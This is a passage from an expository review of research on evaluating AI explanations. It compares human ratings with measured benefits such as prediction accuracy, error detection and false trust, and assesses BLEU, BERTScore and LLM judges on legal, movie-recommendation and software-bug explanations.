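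The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the most influential words or facts with their weights, and Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same output. Prototype shows a similar known case, Decision Boundary shows edits that would reverse the output, and Composite combines the other four. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". The gains below are percentage-point changes in correct predictions for both tests together.

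| Explanation | Rating, reviews | Gain, reviews | Rating, income | Gain, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | 1.0 | 5.36 | 11.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | 3.8 | 5.10 | 0.3 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | 3.7 | 4.20 | 1.7 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | 1.7 | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | 5.3 |

LIME had the highest rating on both tasks, but only its gain on the income task was statistically significant. Composite had the second-highest rating on both tasks and barely helped on the income task. But each gain has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 points, so the table can't show how well ratings predict gains.

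Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants predicted more accurately after seeing an explanation they rated highly. Raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on income. They add that they "have not shown that there is no association". A gain of 5 points per step, near the upper limit of both ranges, would add up to about 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings, which would make ratings quite informative.

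In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the counterfactual test to free-text explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The precision of an explanation is the share of such expectations that the model's answers confirm. GPT-4, for instance, answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

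Annotators also rated how plausible the explanations were. For each input, two models each wrote one explanation before answering and one afterwards. Across these four explanations, plausibility and precision had an average Spearman correlation of 0.021. Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.376, and correcting for their disagreement would raise the correlation with precision to only about 0.03. However, the four sources of explanations were fairly similar, with average precision between 77% and 84% on one of the two tasks, and a wider range would probably have produced a higher correlation. When the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, and raters would probably have found many of those explanations implausible.

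Explanations can also raise people's confidence without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports larger gains, of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, when other language models made the predictions. Such explanations can contain usable information about a model, but human readers may miss it.

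### Preferences and the system's mistakes

Most users need to make their own decisions, not predict what a system will say. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time advised them, and explained its advice either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. Of the 102 participants, 65 saw both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session.

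| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the lists but noticed the AI's mistakes more often with the similar plates. Because the AI was usually right, this difference hardly affected overall accuracy, which works out at about 74% with the plates and 73% with the lists. Choosing the explanation people preferred would have been harmful mainly where mistakes were frequent or serious.

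Ratings were a better guide to whether having an explanation helped at all. Participants who saw explanations rated the AI more helpful than those who saw only its advice (3.78 versus 3.26 out of 5), and they made correct decisions more often (74% versus 68%).

The researchers also gave 183 other people a simulation task with the same two kinds of explanation. These participants predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both, at 64%, and most of them preferred the similar plates. The simulation task therefore didn't show the difference in catching mistakes, and the preference was the opposite of the one in the decision task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict what an AI will decide, but can skip it and follow the AI's advice when making their own decision. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Simulatability is therefore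 also a proxy, and even if ratings don't predict it, they may still predict better decisions.

### Explanations used by a program

Some researchers measure how useful explanations are to a program instead of a person. Kunz and colleagues gave a classifier explanations from two versions of GPT-2. It answered common-sense questions about equally well with either version's explanations, although people had judged one version's reasoning valid far more often. That version also had the higher BERTScore, 0.31 versus 0.25.

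One question asks how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and one of the wrong options is "painful memories". The version with better ratings explained that "painful memories" is not a feeling. The other produced an irrelevant sentence about a person who fears being embarrassed. Kunz and colleagues suggest that words like "embarrassed" might still have pointed the classifier towards a better option.

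The classifier had to learn to use such hints. When the researchers trained it on human explanations and tested it on the two models' explanations, it answered only 25.3% and 23.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.8% when it had no explanations. Training on the models' own explanations raised this to about 46%. When both trained and tested on human explanations, it reached 94.5%, although the raters had found valid reasoning in only 49% of them. Some of these explanations just state that an option is incorrect, which gives a program the answer without teaching a person anything.

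Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found a similar mismatch with reasoning traces, the text some language models write before answering. They trained smaller models on several kinds of trace and asked 100 people to rate the traces. Training on long traces from the model DeepSeek R1 gave the highest accuracy for every model but one. But people rated these traces lowest, at 3.31 out of 5 for helping them understand the answer, compared with 4.86 for short traces that the researchers built using rules.

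These results show that ratings can be a poor guide to what makes good training material. They are weaker evidence about human readers, who haven't practiced on thousands of explanations from the same source and may be reading to decide whether an answer is right. Models also differ in whether explanations help them. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) reports that human explanations improved Llama 3's performance on a health dataset but lowered that of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 by around 10%.

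### Reasoning traces and false trust

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people recognize a language model's wrong answers when they can't easily check them. The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would usually struggle to solve the problem.

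Each of the 125 participants saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
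- the answer with a separately written argument that it was right
- the answer with arguments both for and against it

False trust is the share of the answers a participant accepted that were in fact wrong.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
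| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures support this only in part. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The researchers also write in the introduction that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone, yet false trust was highest when participants saw only the answer. In a footnote, they attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subject.

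Arguments for and against gave the lowest false trust, and the researchers recommend them as a starting point. But the largest difference in correct judgments between any two conditions is 6.6 percentage points. With about 200 judgments per condition, a difference would have to be about 10 points to be statistically significant, even if all the judgments were independent.

The effects also varied with what people knew. Participants who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation, a higher share than with any kind of explanation. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly with no explanation and 58.9% with the full trace.

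After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached that answer. These ratings can be compared directly with how much the explanations actually helped.

| Explanation | Rated helpful | Correct judgments when helpful | Correct judgments when not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for | 83.0% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 64.0% | 50.9% |
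| Summary of trace | 64.0% | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 55.8% | 66.7% |

People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the full trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. The published percentages imply that when they found the trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, so they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones.

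For both kinds of written argument, however, people judged answers more accurately when they found the explanation helpful. If the four conditions contributed equally, participants were right 59.4% of the time after explanations they called helpful and 58.5% of the time after the rest. Overall, helpfulness ratings barely predicted whether someone had judged the answer correctly.

People rated the traces after judging the answers, so the ratings may partly reflect those judgments. Someone who had decided that an answer was wrong might then have rated the trace unhelpful. The study therefore doesn't show that finding a trace helpful causes people to miss errors. Still, a developer who chose the highest-rated format would have picked the one-sided argument, and people accepted more wrong answers with that format than with any other.

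### When better-rated explanations did help

Ratings and benefit agree most clearly in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six answers were right and four wrong. Each group of 20 students saw either the answers alone or the answers with one kind of support, and those with support rated it from 1 to 5.

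| Support | Correct answers | Understanding | Clarity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 |
| Answer alone | 48.5% | – | – | – |

ChatGPT-5's explanations had the highest ratings and led to by far the most correct answers. When ChatGPT-5 was wrong, students who read its explanation still found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer, so the explanations didn't just persuade students to agree. Students who read the explanations also did better than ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60% of the questions.

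This is good evidence that ratings can identify the more useful explanations, although it comes from only ten questions and small groups of students in technical subjects. The paper reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from wrong answers, so one of them may be a copying error, but the 17-point lead over the expert explanations is too large to depend on that detail.

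As on e-SNLI, closeness to the references could have been misleading. A developer would normally use the expert explanations as references, but students preferred the model's explanations and answered more questions correctly when using them.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. Among 27 students, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw an AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal logic better than visual patterns, but the two experiments also used different AI models, so the cause is uncertain.

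Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found both agreement and disagreement between how highly people rated explanations and how much the explanations helped them. They taught 189 people when to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money. After each practice problem, one group got an explanation with a usable reason, such as that someone likely to live long should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group got an empty explanation, such as that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run, and a third got none. Everyone then took a test without help.

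The group with usable reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the group with empty explanations and 2.87 for the group with none. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI. The group with usable reasons rated its explanations as slightly more helpful, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

People who said the explanations had helped them more did tend to make smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.32. Shymanski and colleagues think that people who did well tended to give higher ratings whichever explanations they had read. If they are right, ratings and performance would correlate even if every explanation were useless. The correlation compares people, so a developer can't use it to judge which explanations help more.

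### What a perfect correlation with ratings would establish

If BLEURT correlated perfectly with human ratings of explanations, developers could use it in place of raters, at least for the kinds of explanation, reader and rating question that researchers had tested. But it would measure how much explanations help users only as well as the ratings do.

The usefulness of a score that matched people's ratings perfectly would depend on the task. On the LSAT questions, the explanations that helped most would have scored highest. With the plates of food, the lists that people liked would have scored higher, even though they left people worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. On the Social Security problems, empty and useful explanations would have scored the same because people were equally satisfied with both. The correlation with ratings would be perfect in all three cases, so a developer would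 need measurements of what readers do with the explanations to know which case applied.

The wording of the rating question would also matter. If people rank explanations differently for clarity than for informativeness, a single score can't match both rankings perfectly.

A metric that matched people's ratings perfectly might also make some explanations worse. Developers could generate many explanations for each answer and use the metric to show users the one with the highest predicted rating. When the answer is wrong, that might be the explanation most likely to convince users that the answer is right.

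## Language models as judges of explanations

A developer who distrusts BLEU and can't afford human raters can instead ask a language model to rate explanations. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. It can rate an explanation by any criterion the developer can put into words, and it doesn't need a reference, although many developers give it one. Several studies from 2026 compared judges or similarity scores with people's ratings and grades. In one of them, BLEU did nearly as well as the judge. In another, the judges agreed with people slightly less often than a judge that approved everything would have.

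### Prompting a judge, with and without a reference

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) gave their judges no reference. They prompted the model to imagine looking for a movie on a Friday evening. The prompt describes three movies the user has recently watched, then presents a recommended movie with an explanation and six statements about them, such as that the explanation convinces the user to watch the movie. The model rates its agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, adds a short reason, and returns everything in a fixed, machine-readable format.

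*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) did use references. It is a benchmark of German legal reasoning in which twelve language models solve exam cases and GPT-5.4-mini grades their solutions. The judge's prompt contains the case, an expert's solution and the solution to be graded. It divides 100 points among ten criteria, including 20 points for the right result and 15 for applying the law to the facts, and describes what high, middling and low marks look like on each. The prompt also includes instructions of a kind that BLEU can't follow. The judge has to give comparable credit to a defensible solution that differs from the expert's, avoid penalizing the same mistake twice, and give no points for legal keywords without an argument.

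Automated judges are also attractive because they are fast. *ExCritique* reports interviews with nine researchers and practitioners, five of them at large technology companies. Those in industry said they almost always default to automated judges for evaluating free text, because they need results quickly and can seldom collect human ratings. Academics were more willing to have people rate a small subset and compare those ratings with the automated ones. Three of the nine had never evaluated explanations and drew on similar work, such as judging translations.

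Reference explanations are also hard to find. Wardatzky and colleagues note that recommender systems usually have none, so researchers use substitutes such as user reviews. For explanations of software failures, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, call similarity scores weak proxies, partly because correct explanations can be worded so differently.

A language model judge can give different scores to the same texts, which BLEU never does. When Wardatzky and colleagues ran 14 judges five times each with a little randomness, eight gave identical output in fewer than half of the cases. Different judges can also lead to different conclusions. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) had three models rate explanations on twelve qualities, without references, and then tested which qualities predicted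 people's preferences. On one dataset, conciseness made an explanation more likely to be preferred according to Gemini's ratings, but less likely according to GPT-4o's. Li and colleagues recommend using several judges and reporting each one's results.

Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which explanations people preferred. A plausible explanation can be false, so a language model that predicts these preferences well may score explanations partly on how believable they sound.

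### German exam solutions: BLEU does well

To check their judge, Nagl and colleagues had three reviewers grade each of 45 solutions without knowing who had written it. Each of 15 cases was solved once by an unaided person, once by a person with AI help and once by a language model. These solutions are longer than most explanations, but they have to explain how the law leads to the result.

The table shows how each measure correlated with the average grade. Not every score was available for every solution, so the last column gives the number of solutions in brackets. MoverScore compares two texts by how far the word vectors of one would have to move to match those of the other. Sentence-embedding similarity turns each text into a single vector and compares the vectors.

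| Measure | 15 solutions by language models | All available solutions |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 (45) |
| METEOR | 0.78 | 0.72 (45) |
| MoverScore | 0.85 | 0.85 (22) |
| BERTScore | 0.59 | 0.59 (15) |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | −0.01 | 0.32 (22) |
| LLM judge | 0.64 | 0.76 (45) |

BLEU's correlation of 0.70 is far higher than in the e-ViL or Bayesian network studies. Its lead over sentence-embedding similarity is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.51 to 0.82 for BLEU and from −0.12 to 0.65 for similarity. The results also do not favor word overlap over meaning in general, since MoverScore, which relies on word vectors, had the highest correlation. A single vector for a whole solution may be too coarse, because it mostly reflects the topic, which all solutions to the same case share.

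BLEU probably did well because German law students learn to state a rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and draw a conclusion, in largely standard language. A good solution also has to cite the right provisions, and a citation such as "§ 823 Abs. 1 BGB" lets BLEU match several tokens in a row. The reviewers graded with the same reference-based rubric as the judge, so a solution that raised the same issues in the same order as the expert's would tend to earn points and also use similar wording. Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that any valid grader should therefore show some correlation.

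Length may also raise the correlation. A longer solution has room for more of the required points, and it avoids BLEU's brevity penalty. Researchers can allow for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities are related among texts of the same length:

r(BLEU, grade | length) = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between BLEU and grade, r₂ between BLEU and length, and r₃ between grade and length. If r₂ and r₃ were both 0.60, for example, a correlation of 0.70 would fall to 0.53. Nagl and colleagues report that controlling for length weakened the correlation but didn't remove it, so length explains only part of it.

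Length can still distort BLEU comparisons between systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2,355 words per solution and had a BLEU of 0.094, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1,422 words and had a BLEU of 0.065. Yet the judge scored Opus higher, with 69.3 points to Sonnet's 58.9. BLEU's correlation with the judge's scores was 0.58 for the language models' solutions to these 15 cases, but only 0.13 for short answers to questions about legal principles, which leave less room for standard phrases.

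These data don't show that the judge ranks solutions better than BLEU does. Its correlation with the reviewers' grades was 0.76, which is 0.06 higher than BLEU's, but with only 45 solutions that difference could easily be due to chance. On the 15 solutions written by language models, BLEU was slightly ahead. The judge does give grades that people can interpret, and its average grade was almost identical to the reviewers'.

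Nagl and colleagues also checked whether the judge favored solutions worded like the reference. They subtracted the reviewers' average grade from the judge's and found a correlation of −0.54 between the difference and BLEU. They conclude that the judge rewards overlap less than people do. Another explanation is that the judge's grades are closer to the middle of the scale. It gave Llama 4 an average of 37.8 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 56.1, whereas reviewers gave averages of 19.9 and 77.6 to the few solutions they graded from these models. Such a judge would grade good solutions lower than people do and bad ones higher. Because good solutions had higher BLEU scores, this alone would produce a negative correlation.

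The researchers then tested whether the judge could replace a human reviewer. For each reviewer, they checked whether the judge's grades were about as close to the other reviewers' grades as that reviewer's were, with some allowance for the judge being cheaper. The judge passed for three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, but for none on solutions written by language models. The five other judges the researchers tried also did worse on the language models' solutions. There were so few solutions that the test could easily miss a good judge. But the evidence for this judge is weakest on machine-written text, which is what developers mainly want judges for.

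### Indian appeal judgments: BLEU and lawyers disagree

A second legal study had the opposite result for BLEU. In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) built a system that reads the documents of an Indian appeal case, predicts whether the appeal succeeded, and explains the prediction under headings such as facts, applicable law and reasoning. They ran it with four language models. Three practicing advocates rated 25 explanations from each model on a scale of 1 to 5 for clarity, for how well they linked the facts to the outcome, and for usefulness to a legal professional.

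The researchers also scored explanations against expert-written ones for two collections of cases, PredEx and ILDC_expert. All automatic scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | BLEU, PredEx | BLEU, ILDC_expert | BERTScore, PredEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 3.24 | 1.25 | 82.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 2.74 | 1.01 | 82.90 |
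| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 7.06 | 4.16 | 81.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 1.91 | 81.55 |

Qwen2.5-7B scored far higher than the other models on BLEU and METEOR in both collections, although the advocates rated its explanations about a point lower than GPT-4o mini's for usefulness. The advocates ranked Mistral-7B second, but it had the lowest BLEU score. BERTScore matched their ratings more closely. The two models the advocates preferred scored higher than the other two, and five of the six pairs of models were in the same order as in the usefulness ratings. But with only four models, a score unrelated to usefulness would order at least five pairs the same way one time in six.

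Both studies concern legal reasoning, so the subject alone can't explain why BLEU did well in one and badly in the other. The German solutions followed the same format as their references, and the reviewers graded them with the references in mind. Nair and Anish's explanations differed from the experts' in structure and level of detail, and the advocates rated them using the case documents and the predicted outcome, without a reference. BLEU may therefore predict expert opinion mainly when the experts are checking how much of a reference solution a text contains, which an ordinary reader of an explanation doesn't do.

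Nair and Anish did not use an LLM judge, so their study can't show whether an LLM's ratings would have matched the advocates' ratings. The advocates' usefulness ratings are also opinions, since no advocate had to use an explanation to prepare a case or spot a wrong prediction.

### Movie recommendations: judges and people like long explanations

Wardatzky and colleagues compared judges with a much larger group of people. They took recommendations from a system that finds paths between movies, for example from a movie the user has watched to another in the same genre. A language model wrote explanations of these recommendations from 18 prompts that gave it different information. The 14 judges rated the explanations from every prompt, and 216 people rated a sample of those from five prompts.

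| What the prompt included | People's average rating | Judges' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, aim of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, viewing history, aim of transparency | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The system's path to the movie | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People and the language model judges clearly agreed only on last place. People ranked the judges' favorite fourth, and the two rankings have a Kendall correlation of 0.4. But the top four are so close that their order means little.

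The explanations ranked last were the only ones of the five based on how the system had actually chosen the movie. People's favorites came from a prompt that described the user only as an occasional moviegoer who didn't know how the system worked. It left out the user's tastes and the path, and when prompts lacked these details, the model invented a viewing history or a favorite genre. Participants were rating explanations meant for someone else, and might have noticed false claims about their own tastes more easily. Even so, a developer who followed either set of ratings would have replaced true explanations with made-up ones.

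The explanations based on the path may also have been rated low because they were short. They averaged only about 28 words, fewer than those from any other prompt. Across the explanations, word count had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings and 0.51 with the judges'. Both people and judges also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read, and the judges did so more strongly. A judge that favors long explanations, as people do, will predict their ratings better, but its ratings don't show whether the extra words help anyone. By Goodhart's law, the problem would probably get worse if developers trained their systems to score well with such a judge.

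Larger models tended to agree more closely with people. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend judges with at least 120 billion parameters, since models with 30 billion or fewer gave higher ratings overall and hardly agreed with one another. Grok 4.1 Fast matched people most closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 and a Kendall correlation of 0.41. People agreed little among themselves, with an alpha between 0.04 and 0.11 depending on the prompt, so even a perfect judge could predict only the average opinion, not a particular user's.

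People and the judges differed most on whether the explanation would help the user identify wrong recommendations. People agreed with this statement more than with any other, rating it 3.78 on average, while the judges' average was below 3. People who liked an explanation in other ways also tended to think it would expose errors, but the judges' ratings of this statement didn't follow their other ratings. Explanations easily create false trust, so the judges' lower ratings may be more accurate, but the study didn't test whether anyone could pick out the wrong recommendations.

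### Software failures: high agreement, but little evidence of discrimination

Porbeck and colleagues studied explanations of why a program fails a test. They had GPT-5 mini write 24 explanations of eight bugs, and 12 people with a background in software engineering graded each one pass or fail on four criteria. Three LLM judges then did the same. The table gives averages for the three judges. Its last column shows how often a judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with people.

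| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by judges | Agreement | Agreement if everything passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Explains the causal chain clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Says what to do next | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | 58.3% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are a reliable proxy on the first three criteria, which concern causes and actions, but not on brevity. The judges were more lenient about brevity than people were, passing 90% of the explanations compared with 58%. People also found brevity the hardest criterion to apply, and they never all agreed on whether an explanation met it.

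The high agreement on causes and actions is weaker evidence than it seems, because people passed most of the explanations and a judge could often agree with them by passing nearly everything. Grok 4.1 Fast judged that every explanation said what to do next, so its 90.3% agreement on that criterion is the share that people passed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is between 0 and about 0.09 on all four criteria. The judges may still be able to recognize a bad explanation of a bug, but this sample contained too few to tell. A better test would include explanations with known mistakes, such as the wrong line of code or a cause that couldn't produce the failure.

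The researchers also tested whether explanations with higher scores were more useful, but to language models rather than people. Each explanation could earn one point for each of six criteria. A model judged four of the criteria, and the other two were calculated automatically. A model then tried to fix the bug using the explanation, and the researchers reran the failed test. In the largest set of experiments, DeepSeek V3.2 fixed the bug in 89.1% of attempts with explanations from the top quarter of scores and 34.1% with those from the bottom quarter. With no explanation, it fixed the bug in 50.0% of attempts.

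This is a measured outcome, and it suggests that poor explanations can do harm. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. The same model wrote the explanations, judged them and fixed the bugs, and the researchers pooled results from twelve bugs. If a bug is easy for a model to understand, the model will probably explain it well and fix it, even if the explanation contributes nothing. Even a comparison that isolated the effect wouldn't show whether a programmer would benefit.

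### One model certifies another's explanations

Researchers at Apple used one model to judge whether another's explanations were useful. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes Exp-Eval, a system that predicts the ratings people would give a text, such as a news summary. One small model explains the text's strengths and weaknesses, and another uses the explanation to predict the human rating. During training, the explaining model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the rating model gives to the actual human rating. If an explanation raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.50, the reward rises by about 0.69.

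The researchers then asked a separate model, Qwen-3-VL-32B, to judge whether each explanation was useful. To count as useful, an explanation had to identify relevant evidence, connect it to the task, contain enough substance for a reader to understand the evaluation, and be specific to the task. As a check, they replaced parts of some explanations with generic text. The table compares the system before and after the reward training.

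| Task | Correlation with human ratings, before and after | Accepted as useful, before and after | Accepted with generic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of news summaries | 0.46, 0.48 | 97.7%, 98.2% | 68.0% |
| Success of attempts to get harmful instructions | 0.66, 0.71 | 83.7%, 84.6% | 33.8% |
| Readers' ratings of books | 0.25, 0.35 | 99.9%, 99.9% | 84.6% |

Qwen accepted the altered explanations less often, so it was not approving everything. It still accepted most of them on two of the three tasks, though some may have deserved acceptance because only parts of them had changed. The acceptance rates therefore suggest only that Qwen rated the explanations as mostly specific and relevant. None of the four criteria explicitly requires the evidence to be correct.

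Qwen's verdicts also did not reflect the one kind of usefulness the study measured. On book ratings, reward training raised the system's correlation with human ratings from 0.25 to 0.35, while Qwen's acceptance rate stayed at 99.9%. Part of the gain in correlation may have come from further training of the rating model. Still, an acceptance rate so close to 100% leaves almost no room to detect an improvement.

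There is also reason to check Qwen's judgments against people's before relying on them. When Ghari and colleagues had Qwen predict human ratings on the same three tasks, its predictions had correlations of only 0.34, 0.31 and 0.24 with the actual ratings. Qwen might do better at judging explanations, which those tasks didn't involve, but the study includes no human judgments of usefulness for comparison. The researchers could test whether the explanations help people by showing users some of Exp-Eval's predicted ratings, with and without explanations, and measuring how often they spot the wrong ones.

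None of these studies measured whether better explanations helped human readers. BenGER comes closest, because some participants solved cases with AI help. The judge gave their solutions 15.7 more points on average than those by unaided participants. In the smaller sample that people graded blind, the difference was 13.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 29.5. But participants could use any language model they liked, and nobody recorded which, so the gain can't be attributed to the quality of any explanation. Li and colleagues leave for future work how an explanation's qualities affect people's performance and their ability to detect a model's errors.
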